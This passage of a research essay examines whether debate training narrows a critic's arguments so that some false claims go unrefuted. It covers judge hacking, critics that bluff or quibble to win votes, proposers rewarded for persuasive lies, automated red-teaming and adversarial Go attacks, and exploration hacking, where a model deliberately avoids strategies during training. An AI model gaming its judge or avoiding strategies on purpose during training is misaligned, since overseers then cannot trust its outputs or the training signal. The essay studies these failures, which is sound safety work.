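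Some of the missing work could easily start with the published Qwen debates, which cover 20 random questions at six points in training. Sorting the critiques by the flaw they name would show whether the range of flaws across questions narrows during training, as it would if the critic came to say the same thing about everything. This would be much less useful for studying rare arguments, which usually don't appear in so small a sample.

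### Why a critic repeats itself

A critic that keeps making the same kind of objection may have lost the ability to find a better one. Alternatively, the judge may reward that objection regardless of what the solution contains. Or the critic may have learned a sound general method, such as checking every step, and be right to use it each time. These explanations predict different experimental results.

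| Explanation | Against correct solutions | When someone supplies a sound refutation that the critic did not make |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exploration | The usual objection may win or lose | The supplied refutation wins more votes |
| A judge that rewards the objection everywhere | The usual objection still wins votes | The supplied refutation wins few extra votes |
| A sound general method | The critic wins few votes | This rarely happens, because the critic usually names the flaw itself |

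An experimenter could therefore plant known flaws in correct solutions, collect the trained critic's responses, and give the judge both those responses and a refutation written by someone else. To show that training removed an argument, the experimenter would also need to show that the critic sometimes made it before training. Otherwise the critic may never have been able to make it. None of the three experiments includes such a test.

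The explanation based on the judge best fits the Qwen critic, whose attack kept working on correct solutions, and the bluffing in front of the weakened Gemini judge. In the main DeepMind runs, the valid objection to the product of two sums looks like it came from a sound method, because the critic found a specific flaw and the judge confirmed it. The quibbles in the same runs look more like small-scale judge hacking.

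These experiments provide no direct evidence of lost exploration, but none tested for it in a way that would have detected it. Both prompts led to the same behaviour, which is slight evidence against it. When chance or small initial differences determine which arguments survive, different starting points should sometimes lead to different habits, as happened with the formats in Zhao and colleagues' models. The agreement between the prompts therefore suggests that the reward had more influence than chance or the starting point. Because the judge was the same for both prompts, the agreement does not show whether the reward favoured good arguments or merely persuasive ones.

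A critic can lose specific refutations both because its judge is easily persuaded and because it explores too little. Suppose a vague objection wins 80% of a judge's votes on every solution, and the correct refutation wins 90%. The critic gains only 10 points by finding the refutation. With a stricter judge that gave the vague objection 10%, it would gain 80. An easily persuaded judge therefore weakens the pressure to keep specific refutations. Once they become rare enough, the critic may explore too little to recover them, even if the judge improves.

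### Trained critics and fixed critics

If a critic did not need training, developers could prevent this kind of narrowing by leaving it untrained. Researchers disagree about whether that would work.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied the question in 2026 with best-of-N selection, which imitates some effects of training without changing a model's weights. For each problem, the researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each one, and a judge scored every pair. Optimising the critic meant favouring the critiques that did the most damage. If m is the number of draws and r is a critique's rank, with 50 the most damaging, the chance of selecting that critique is

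P(r) = (r/50)^m − ((r − 1)/50)^m

With one draw, every critique has a 2% chance of being selected. With ten, the most damaging critique has an 18% chance, and there is a 65% chance that the selected critique is one of the top five. The researchers optimised the proposer in the same way, favouring solutions that survived their critiques.

The main experiment covered 28 coding problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the judge was a smaller open model. On the coding problems, optimising solutions against the judge alone made them more persuasive and less accurate. Adding an unoptimised critic removed this effect. Optimising the critic as well made no clear difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of task.

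Arcadia Alignment calls this comparison inconclusive because sampling noise could hide small improvements. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten coding problems, where the more damaging critiques tended to include a numerical counterexample. Optimising it reduced accuracy on another problem, where even the optimised critic could not find a working counterexample.

A critic that looked for a counterexample every time would have a good reason to repeat itself, because this is a sound general method. But the critic can still make a mistake in applying it, and the judge's approval doesn't rule that out. In one published case, a program uses a wrong formula for the average number of steps in a random walk. One critique tests the formula on a small example, claims that the correct value is 4 while the formula gives 6, and convinces the judge completely. The formula does fail on this example,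 but the correct value is 5.

In a follow-up analysis, the researchers separated two ways of using extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques greatly improved accuracy. Selecting the most damaging critiques added little, except on coding problems where the proposer could reply. Averaging depends on variety, because the judge would give identical critiques of a solution the same score and the average would add nothing. Training that narrowed a critic to one objection would therefore remove much of this benefit.

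Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that it is essential to train the critic alongside the proposer rather than keep it fixed. In their preliminary experiments, debates that used frozen critics or allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse. However, they give no figures for these experiments and do not describe the frozen critics' prompts, so the result alone cannot support such a strong conclusion.

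The two findings may be compatible. Best-of-N selection chooses among solutions that the proposer could already produce, one problem at a time. With reinforcement learning, the proposer can reuse a trick that worked on one problem on thousands of others, which gives it far more opportunity to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that optimising the critic might start to help once the proposer has learned to exploit the unoptimised one.

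The critics may have differed too. Arcadia Alignment told its critic to attack every solution and never concede, whereas the DeepMind critic often conceded at the start of training. If the frozen critics at DeepMind also conceded often, they would have given the judge little help, and a more combative prompt might have achieved some of what training did.

A direct comparison would involve training the same proposer twice, once against a critic that learns alongside it and once against a frozen copy of that critic with the same prompt. Testing both critics on planted flaws could then show whether the trained critic had stopped catching errors that the frozen copy caught.

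## Loss of variety in trained red-teamers and game players

No experiment has counted the arguments that debate critics stop using as they train, so the closest evidence comes from other systems trained by competition. Red-teamers are language models that learn to write prompts that make another model misbehave. Experiments show that training makes their prompts more alike, but not that this loss of variety hid any weakness. Go programs that learned by playing themselves have a hidden flaw that lets very weak opponents beat them, but it is unclear whether the programs were ever able to defend against this attack.

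### Red-teamers that repeat themselves

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to judge whether each reply was offensive. Before reinforcement learning, 18,444 of half a million questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply. After it, over 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the same word.

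That run had the weakest of three KL penalties. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those written by paid human testers. This fits the formula for the KL optimum.

In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) also changed the reward, adding an entropy bonus and a novelty reward so that a new success earned more than a repeated one. They measured variety over all the prompts that a red-teamer wrote during training, so a model that used only one attack at a time would still score well if it switched attacks as training went on. This measure suits a search for weaknesses, where every past success is still useful, but it would suit a debate critic less well, because the critic has to answer each false claim with the arguments it produces at the time.

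Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, trained a red-teamer on a varied set of generated goals, each with its own scoring rule, so a prompt that achieves one goal may earn nothing on another. *DiveR-CT* (2024) argues that rewards for novelty fade over a long training run when they depend on comparison with the model's past prompts.

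### A closer measurement

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracked the variety of attacks throughout training. An attacker with 14 billion parameters and a smaller defender trained together for 12 rounds. The attacker received a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At each checkpoint, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 test requests. Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request and compared it with the distance before training. The table reports success against the original, untrained defender.

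| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety retained | 63% | 61% | 63% |
| Variety retained, attacks of similar length | 71% | 68% | 72% |
| Success on the first attempt, before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Success on the first attempt, after training | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Share of successful training attacks in the largest category | 79% | 63% | 32% |

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported a similar loss of variety earlier in 2026. In two of Tava's runs, variety first rose to 141% and 166% of its starting level, then fell. The entropy formula predicts such a rise when the first successes come from outputs that were rare before training.

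Some of the measured loss of variety comes from the attacks getting longer. In two runs they roughly doubled in length, and longer attacks had more similar embeddings even before training. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss fell from nearly 40% to about 30%. Tava had also seen most of the results before deciding when to stop, so the reported margins of error are probably too narrow.

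The last row of the table matters most for debate. An automated method sorted successful attacks into seven categories. Run 1 ended with 79% of them in one category, while the largest category in run 3 had 32%. Yet both runs had kept the same share of their variety as measured by embeddings. The sorting was crude and no person checked it, but the contrast is large. An embedding score can therefore miss the difference between an attacker with one main method and one with several.

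The narrower attackers also succeeded on more requests. Before training, at least one of eight attempts worked on 15% to 23% of the test requests, depending on the run. After training, the figure was 100% in every run. So variety can fall while pass@8 rises, as it did for some of the mathematics models.

### Red-teamers compared with critics

The red-teamer in Perez and colleagues' experiment received the same instructions every time and faced a fixed target, so repeating a single question that always worked would have earned it full reward indefinitely. A debate critic responds to a particular claim, and an objection that refutes one false claim will usually fail against another. Debate therefore puts some pressure on the critic to vary its objections from claim to claim.

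Tava's attacker lost variety even though it received a particular request each time. It exploited a weakness in the defender, so one method could work for many requests. The nearest equivalent in debate is a weakness in the judge. A critic that learns to win by condemning every solution behaves much like a red-teamer attacking the judge. The red-teaming results are therefore better evidence about judge hacking than about the loss of sound refutations.

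An opponent that learns should make repeated attacks less effective, but Tava's defender did not learn fast enough to do so. The attacker's success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% to about 40% over training. While an attack still works that well, training puts little pressure on the attacker to find another. A critic could likewise keep repeating one criticism if the proposer is slow to correct a common error. Tava did not include a comparison with a frozen defender, so the experiment cannot show whether the defender's learning slowed the loss of variety.

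### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search then explores possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better with more visits per move.

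Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training an adversary program against a frozen copy of it. The adversary started with random weights, which encouraged it to explore, and faced stronger versions of KataGo as it improved. The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early, so the researchers added a rule that blocked this trick and trained again.

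The new adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, and often did not reflect the danger until one move before the capture. The table gives the adversary's results against KataGo without the added rule.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
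|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Training the adversary, which loses to amateurs, took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server.

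### How the defences fared

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was already under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 of its test games against a new KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

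In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how well new ring attacks worked against each defence. The figure for the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article by the research organisation FAR.AI.

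| Defence | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Games started from ring positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Games started from ring positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same program and adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
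| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After nine rounds, KataGo could usually beat every earlier adversary, and the separately trained adversary succeeded only when KataGo searched little. But training that adversary took less than 5% of the computation used for the program it attacked.

The new attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues say that a person would find these differences minor and could defend against all the attacks with about the same effort. A person would therefore group them together, but a network that had learned to stop some of them remained vulnerable to others. The same could be true of a critic's skipped-case objections in number theory and geometry.

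They also found a different weakness in the December 2023 network, the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. The attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

More recent work has improved the network's design. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) mixed transformer layers with convolutional ones. On 24 recorded games by the original adversary, this reduced the attack's estimated success from 70.4% to 23.9%. The test used a known attack, which the earlier defences could also resist. In July 2026 KataGo made its first official release that supports transformer models. These models are stronger than its previous ones, but the results of Tseng and colleagues suggest that they may still be vulnerable to a newly trained adversary.

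### Lost exploration, rare positions or network design

David Wu, who created KataGo, was more than 70% confident that the main cause of the misjudgement was the network's design together with a shortage of examples. In a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he suggests that the network counts the empty points around a group by passing totals from stone to stone. In a ring the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts some points more than once and overestimates the group's safety. He estimates that large rings in any danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, too few for training to favour a better method. As evidence, he notes that the misjudgement disappears when someone edits the position to break the ring, even if the position's other important features stay the same.

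Tseng and colleagues rule out convolutional design as the cause, because their transformer had the same weakness. They call self-play "a likely remaining candidate", since a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may stop exploring. They reach this conclusion by elimination and did not test it by training a program with another method. They also allow that the cause might be deep learning in general.

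The experiment by Ju and colleagues partly tests whether the weakness depends on self-play. Their purely convolutional network learned from a million games between strong human players and never trained by self-play, yet the attack still succeeded against it an estimated 70.4% of the time. The weakness can therefore arise without self-play. Large rings are rare in human games too, so a shortage of examples is a simpler explanation for the weakness in both kinds of training. Network design still matters because it affects how many examples a network needs, and the mixed network did better with the same games.

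Self-play can nevertheless keep those examples scarce. The standard method, AlphaZero, starts every game from the opening position. In *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, Trudeau and Bowling (2023) started games from positions throughout the game instead, and their program visited more distinct positions and predicted results more accurately. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes that KataGo already varied its starting positions, either by playing a few moves sampled from its own network or by slightly changing positions from its earlier games. However, both methods tend to produce positions close to those the program already plays.

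The gift attack has a somewhat different explanation. In comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu notes that the arrangement of stones is fairly common in real games and usually harmless. It is dangerous only because of a rule against repeating earlier positions, and that rule almost never affects the result of a game. When Wu changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same. Self-play had reached the arrangement many times, but hardly ever in a game where the rule mattered.

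None of this establishes that KataGo forgot a defence it once had. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on the final network also worked on a network from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on a much earlier one. The earliest network might have judged rings better, or it might have played in a way that didn't produce them.

### Go compared with debate

The rules of Go always determine the correct winner, so judging errors cannot explain KataGo's blind spot. Even a perfect debate judge would therefore not guarantee that training finds every refutation. The attack on KataGo wins almost every game, so the reward for finding it would have been very large, but self-play never produced the attack often enough for KataGo to learn from it.

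Using one model on both sides may have made this harder. If a network rates a ring as safe, it will build one when it plays White and have no reason to attack one when it plays Black. A debater that plays both proposer and critic could have the same problem, because a model that misses an error when writing a solution may also miss it when reviewing one.

A critic has the false claim in front of it from the start, whereas KataGo's opponent had to steer the game towards a ring over many moves. But this advantage helps only if the critic can recognise what is wrong with the claim, and KataGo misjudged rings that were already on the board, sometimes after a search of millions of visits.

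Language models also learn from human text before debate training, whereas KataGo learned from its own games. A critic may therefore already be able to produce a refutation that it would never have found through self-play, and training could make it stop using that refutation. KataGo's failure to learn about rings is not evidence of that kind of loss.

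## The argument that narrowing leaves lies unchallenged

Without direct evidence that critics lose refutations or that proposers exploit the loss, the case for expecting this is an argument with five premises:

1. False claims fall into families, and different families need different refutations.
2. Training concentrates the critic on the refutations that win against the claims the proposer is making now.
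3. The other refutations become too rare to deter the lies they would expose.
4. The proposer then earns more by lying in the neglected families, so training moves it towards those lies.
5. Neither the judge's verdicts nor the reward curve reveals the change.

A lie here is any false claim that the proposer defends. The proposer need not intend to deceive anyone, because training favours whatever wins.

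### The deterrence threshold

Suppose an honest answer wins 70% of its debates. A lie wins 80% if the critic fails to refute it and 10% if the critic succeeds. If the critic finds the refutation with probability q, the lie's overall win rate is

0.8(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.8 − 0.7q

This equals 0.7 when q is 1/7, or about 14%. Below that, lying pays.

If the critic finds the refutation 30% of the time, the lie wins 59% of its debates. That is 11 points below the win rate for honesty, so training pushes the proposer away from the lie. If the critic finds the refutation only 1% of the time, the lie wins 79.3% of its debates, over nine points above honesty. The second critic can still make the argument, but too rarely to offset what the proposer gains in the other 99% of debates.

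More generally, let h be the honest answer's win rate, u the unrefuted lie's and v the refuted lie's. Provided that a refutation hurts the lie, lying pays when

q < (u − h) / (u − v)

| Honest answer wins | Unrefuted lie wins | Refuted lie wins | Lying pays when q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 78% | 80% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 80% | 10% | 43% |
| 70% | 95% | 10% | 29% |
| 70% | 80% | 0% | 12.5% |
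| 70% | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 80% | 75% | Any value |

Near the original numbers, changing the honest answer's win rate by one percentage point moves the threshold by 1.4 points, and the same change to the unrefuted lie's win rate moves it by 1.2. Changing the refuted lie's win rate by one point moves the threshold by only 0.2, but the result changes completely if the judge largely ignores refutations.

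The critic's range matters only if an unrefuted lie can win more often than an honest answer. This can happen because the proposer can choose a lie to suit the judge but cannot change the honest answer. When Kenton and colleagues trained a proposer without a critic, the judge voted for it more often as its accuracy fell, which suggests that some wrong solutions were more persuasive than the right ones.

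The honest answer's win rate also depends on the question. If the proposer can't work out the answer, the honest response is to say so. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a debater for admitting ignorance if it can show that the ignorance is justified. If such an admission won 40% of the time, lying would win more often for any q below 57%, so a critic needs to be much more reliable on questions that are too hard for the proposer. The critic's quibbles can also raise the threshold. If they lowered the win rate of honest answers by ten percentage points and didn't affect lies, the original threshold would double to 29%.

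A wider range of arguments from the critic would barely help with some judges. In the two pairings of models where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate, adding a critic made the judge much less likely to check claims itself. A refuted lie then wins nearly as often as an unrefuted one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites work showing that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied panel of judges may reduce this risk.

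### One method for many lies

If one general method exposed every lie, it wouldn't matter how many families there were. Irving and colleagues describe such a method for counting questions. Suppose a proposer says there are 19 prime numbers up to 64, when there are really 18. It must also say how many there are up to 32. If it correctly says 11, its total implies 8 primes between 33 and 64, but there are only 7. The critic points to that half, and the proposer must divide it again. After six halvings, the proposer must claim that a single number, such as 57, is prime, which the judge can check. The same method exposes any false count, so a critic that narrowed to it would lose nothing on these questions.

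Checking every step is a similar method for written solutions, but it can miss lies that contain no bad step, such as skipped cases and misread questions. Buhl and colleagues give another example, an argument that defines a term differently in different places. Each part can look valid alone, and the flaw appears only when someone compares the definitions.

A general method also has to expose false claims in every family often enough to deter them. Suppose step-checking exposes 60% of false claims overall but only 5% of those that rely on a shifting definition. The average is far above the 14% threshold, but a debater still gains by telling lies that shift a definition. The argument therefore holds even if the families don't each need a separate refutation, as long as the critic's usual method does badly on some false claims.

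Many lies can be refuted in several ways, which makes them harder to sustain. A critic that could refute a lie in three ways, and used each in a different 5% of debates, would refute it 15% of the time, just enough to remove the proposer's incentive to tell it. But training rewards the proposer for lies that go unrefuted, and those tend to have few refutations.

A critic may also have a good general method for spotting wrong answers but not for winning debates about them. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train a critic on solutions from a fixed model. The critic learned to tell whether a solution was correct reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge was the problem, since its verdicts may have been too noisy or too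 hard to change.

### Mistakes that keep refutations in use

Training can preserve a refutation even if the proposer never exploits its absence, because the critic gets practice from the proposer's ordinary mistakes. The DeepMind proposer still got about a quarter of the validation problems wrong at its peak, so its critic had many errors to find. If one solution in 200 misused a theorem, 10,000 critic turns would include about 50 such solutions. With eight critiques of each, the critic would have 400 chances to earn a reward for pointing out the misuse.

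This is a good reason to doubt that a critic will lose its answers to common mistakes, but a weaker one for lies that rely on errors proposers rarely make by accident. If a proposer never shifts a definition unintentionally, its critic gets no practice in exposing that trick. The critic also gets less and less practice as the proposer improves. The cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies, would start this way.

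An unused argument fades only if training on other claims happens to reduce its probability. Something similar happened in mathematics, where models gave fewer distinct answers after training, even to problems they had not solved. Nobody has measured this effect in critics.

A refutation can also be too rare to deter a lie but still common enough for training to reinforce, such as one the critic makes 1% of the time. Further training might then restore the refutation and close the gap.

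### How the proposer finds the gap

A missing refutation does harm only if the proposer starts telling lies that the refutation would have exposed. The proposer's policy narrows too, and it may settle on honest answers before it samples a lie that would be rewarded. Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They told the proposer to give wrong answers, and at first it did, sometimes revealing the instruction in its solution. Training against an ordinary critic overrode the instruction, and the proposer's peak accuracy was similar to that of one given the normal prompt. The researchers think solving the problem was the easier way to win.

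So a proposer that starts out lying does not necessarily keep lying. But average accuracy cannot show whether it still lies in a few families. The trained proposer gave many wrong answers, and the researchers do not report sorting them by the refutation each one needed.

The proposer also doesn't have to search for lies from scratch, because it already makes mistakes that can serve as lies. Suppose the critic finds the refutation 1% of the time, and half the solutions in a group contain the lie and half are honest. The average reward is 0.7465, so a lie has an average advantage of +0.0465 and an honest answer has −0.0465. Training then reinforces the mistake just as it would reinforce a good idea.

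How far the lie spreads to other questions depends on why it wins. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones widened much more with the answer key than with the judge. They infer that learning to persuade a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, perhaps because a judge's exploitable errors are similar from one question to the next. A lie that relies partly on such an error could therefore spread widely from a few questions, while one that depends on a single theorem can spread only to questions where the theorem seems to apply.

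### What the judge and the reward curve show

An unrefuted lie looks to a judge like any other claim that has survived criticism. It is also hard to detect from the reward curve. If the profitable lie is available on 5% of questions and the proposer switches from honesty to lying on all of those questions, its average reward rises by 0.05 × 0.093, which is less than half a percentage point. Anyone who noticed the increase could take it for an improvement.

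Accuracy would fall by five points. Developers could easily see this with an answer key, but they would use debate mainly for questions that don't have one.

A flat reward curve is also ambiguous. The DeepMind critic's reward levelled off fairly early, although the side experiment showed that the same model could learn to recognise wrong solutions. The critic might have stopped improving because it missed some refutations, because the judge rejected some that it found, or both.

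However, developers can look beyond verdicts and rewards. A test with planted flaws could reveal the gap, but only if someone thinks to include the right kind.

### A critic that sees the claim before it replies

The most serious objection is that a good critic doesn't need to vary its arguments at all when faced with a given claim. In the usual form of debate, the critic reads the claim before it replies. Let w(c, x) be the average reward for giving critique c in reply to claim x. A critic that chooses at random from several critiques earns

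Σ_c π(c | x) w(c, x) ≤ max_c w(c, x)

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so always giving the best critique does at least as well as any mixture of critiques. The best strategy for the whole game can therefore be a fixed rule that assigns one critique to each claim. A critic following this rule would have zero argument entropy on every claim and would still refute every lie for which it can find a refutation. If the judge responded as in the example, lying would bring no advantage.

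Low entropy is therefore not itself the defect. Once a critic is trained, extra randomness can even do harm. If the critic can produce the refutation but uses it only 90% of the time for variety, the lie's win rate rises from 10% to 17%.

Variety still matters during training, because a critic that becomes predictable too early can settle on the wrong rule before it has sampled the alternatives.

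The fixed rule that is optimal for the whole game also has to include replies to lies that the proposer no longer tells. An honest proposer stays honest because the critic would refute its lies. But while the proposer is honest, the critic never makes those refutations, so training stops rewarding the ability to make them. Keeping the critic's entropy high on honest claims would not necessarily preserve the refutations, because the critic would still get no practice on lies.

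Given this objection, researchers should test whether the critic has a good reply to each kind of false claim, including kinds that have become rare. The test should not penalize a critic for giving the same reply every time it meets a given kind of claim.

### When the critic has to guess

The proof assumes that the critic can respond to everything relevant about the claim. Irving and colleagues note two cases where this assumption fails. One is a debate in which both sides speak at the same time, which they considered as a way to remove any advantage from speaking order. The critic then has to choose its attack before it sees the claim, and good play may require choosing among moves at random.

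Suppose there are two lies, each with its own refutation, and the critic can make one objection. If it always makes the same one, the proposer tells the other lie and wins 80% of the time. If it makes each objection half the time, either lie wins only 45% of the time, well below the 70% for honesty. With n lies and n equally likely objections, the win rate for lying is 0.8 − 0.7/n. Lying does as well as honesty when there are seven lies, and better when there are eight, winning 71% of the time. A critic that can only guess therefore cannot deter an unlimited number of lies, even if it chooses each objection equally often.

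In the other case, the critic has too little capacity to use what it sees. It may read the whole claim and still be unable to tell which flaw it contains, so it guesses much as before. The DeepMind critic saw the proposer's solution but not its private reasoning, and the word limit left little room for more than one guess. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which they expected would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

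Even a critic that has to guess where to attack could do it without randomness. It could choose its attack based on irrelevant details of the wording. If the proposer couldn't predict the choice, it would face the same odds as if the choice were random. The proposer may find this prediction easier when one model plays both roles.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, studied how players can learn to randomize among moves when those moves include every sentence of a given length. They measured regret, which is how much more a player would have earned by repeating the single best move in every round. In a zero-sum game, if both players keep their regret low, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

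A simple way to learn is to choose the move that would have done best against everything the opponent has done so far. But this makes a player predictable. With N possible moves, earlier theory shows that no efficient algorithm based on such exact best responses can guarantee regret much below √N. A smoothed best response adds a random amount rᵢ to each move's score before choosing:

next move = the i that maximises (past score of i + rᵢ)

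This reduces the regret to order √(T ln N). With 2¹⁰⁰ possible sentences, √N is about 10¹⁵, while ln N is only about 69. The noise makes the player harder to exploit without requiring it to try every sentence. However, the result assumes that the player can find the best sentence for any set of noisy scores, which a narrowed critic may fail to do.

Chen and colleagues tried the idea in debates on 100 reading-comprehension questions. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge. One debater defended the right answer and the other defended the most tempting wrong one, and only the debaters could see the passage. In the control condition, GPT-3.5 always chose its most likely next token in all three roles. One variant added noise to the judge's probabilities before the debaters saw them, another had the debaters sample their words at a temperature of 0.8, and a third did both.

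All three variants increased the share of correct verdicts. The combined variant did best, but its improvement over the control was barely significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.045). A two-tailed test would give about 0.09, and the researchers compared three variants on only 100 questions. They did not train the debaters or count the debaters' arguments. The noise may have helped by changing the wording or by making the judge less likely to abstain. The experiment is weak evidence that randomness helps in debate, but it does not show that mixing prevents a critic from neglecting refutations.

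### Narrowing and deliberate avoidance

A critic could also neglect a refutation on purpose, which would be exploration hacking. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally by two conditions. On some part of the training data, the model almost never produces the outputs that the developer wants to reinforce, and it has the latent ability to produce them. Neither condition requires a motive, so a critic that had narrowed by accident could meet both. The two cases differ in whether the critic neglects the refutation strategically, which the sampled arguments alone may not reveal.

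Evidence against deliberate avoidance does not rule out accidental narrowing. Jang and colleagues treat awareness of being in training as a necessary component of exploration hacking, so a developer who showed that a critic lacked this awareness would have a strong case that it was not avoiding arguments on purpose. But the critic's range of arguments could still narrow, because the updates that favour common winning arguments do not depend on that awareness.

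Evidence that a critic's arguments have not narrowed overall does not rule out deliberate avoidance either. If a critic used 20 arguments equally often and then deliberately dropped one, its argument entropy would fall only from 3.00 to 2.94 nats, even though one family of lies would now go unchallenged.

Measuring how often the critic makes the needed refutation is more informative. If it does so often during training, it is neither avoiding the refutation nor failing to find it, at least on those claims. A separate test with planted flaws gives weaker evidence about deliberate avoidance, because a model that recognised the test could behave differently there. Accidental narrowing doesn't depend on whether the model recognises the test, so it should still show up if the planted flaws resemble the lies that matter.

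### The exploration guarantee

The safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the debaters are not missing high rewards from strategies they have not explored. The guarantee applies to missed rewards whatever the cause, so in principle it covers accidental narrowing as well as exploration hacking.

Their argument still concentrates on exploration hacking, although they describe the view that it is the main danger as mostly a hunch. UK AISI, the British government institute where Buhl and colleagues work, says in its summary of the result that debate could limit misaligned outputs "as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training". That condition is not enough by itself, because a critic that narrowed by accident could miss the same rewards.

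Buhl and colleagues list six possible sources of evidence and say they do not yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee. They proposed these sources mainly with exploration hacking in mind, but most could also help with accidental narrowing.

| Proposed evidence | Bearing on accidental narrowing |
|---|---|
| A model that predicts the reward from further exploration | Could flag a missing refutation if it has learned from similar gaps |
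| Best-of-n sampling from a trusted model | Finds the refutation if the trusted model makes it within n attempts |
| Formal explanations based on the network's internal workings | Could suggest whether training stopped at an equilibrium or for lack of exploration |
| Analysis of structure in the model's weights | Could point to extra training data that would greatly change the reward |
| Studies of models built to practise exploration hacking | Little direct bearing, because those models avoid strategies on purpose |
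| Further training of one debater while the other stays fixed | Finds the refutation if the extra training samples it |

A reliable way to make models explore would also help, but *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that it is unclear which exploration techniques from other areas of deep reinforcement learning, if any, will scale to language models. One difficulty is measuring how new an output is among so many possible texts. A developer who wants to show that a critic has tried every useful kind of argument faces the same problem.

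Even a successful guarantee would let some lies go unchallenged, because Buhl and colleagues define equilibrium by a policy's expected reward across all debates. In the example with q at 1%, the critic earns an average of 0.207 against the lie but could earn 0.9 by always refuting it, a shortfall of 0.693 per debate in which the lie appears. If a test could show that the critic's average shortfall across all debates was no more than 0.01, such lies could still appear in 1.4% of debates. Buhl and colleagues accept a small error rate because they restrict their case to settings where a few mistakes cannot do much damage.

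The guarantee also has to cover the proposer. If the proposer is currently honest, the critic loses no reward by forgetting a refutation, so measuring the critic's missed reward would not reveal the problem. But the proposer is forgoing a reward of 0.093 on every question where the lie would work. A developer could look for this by training the proposer further against a fixed critic and checking whether the proposer starts to win with false claims.

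To check the critic, the developer would train it further against a fixed proposer that already tells such lies. If the proposer's win rate fell sharply, the critic had been missing something. If it barely changed, the critic might already have been playing well, or the extra training, like the original run, might have failed to sample a refutation. The second explanation is more likely when the extra training starts from the narrowed critic, so the check would be more convincing if the developer also trained a fresh critic from the model as it was before debate training.

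## Whether further training restores a lost refutation

Further training might close a gap in the critic's repertoire without any such check. Once the proposer starts telling a lie that the critic rarely refutes, the refutation earns far more reward than the critic's usual objection, so training should bring it back. In the running example, the critic wins 90% of its debates against the lie when it uses the refutation and 20% when it gives any other reply. This incentive is strong, but how quickly the critic responds depends mainly on how rare the refutation has become.

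### Waiting for the first success

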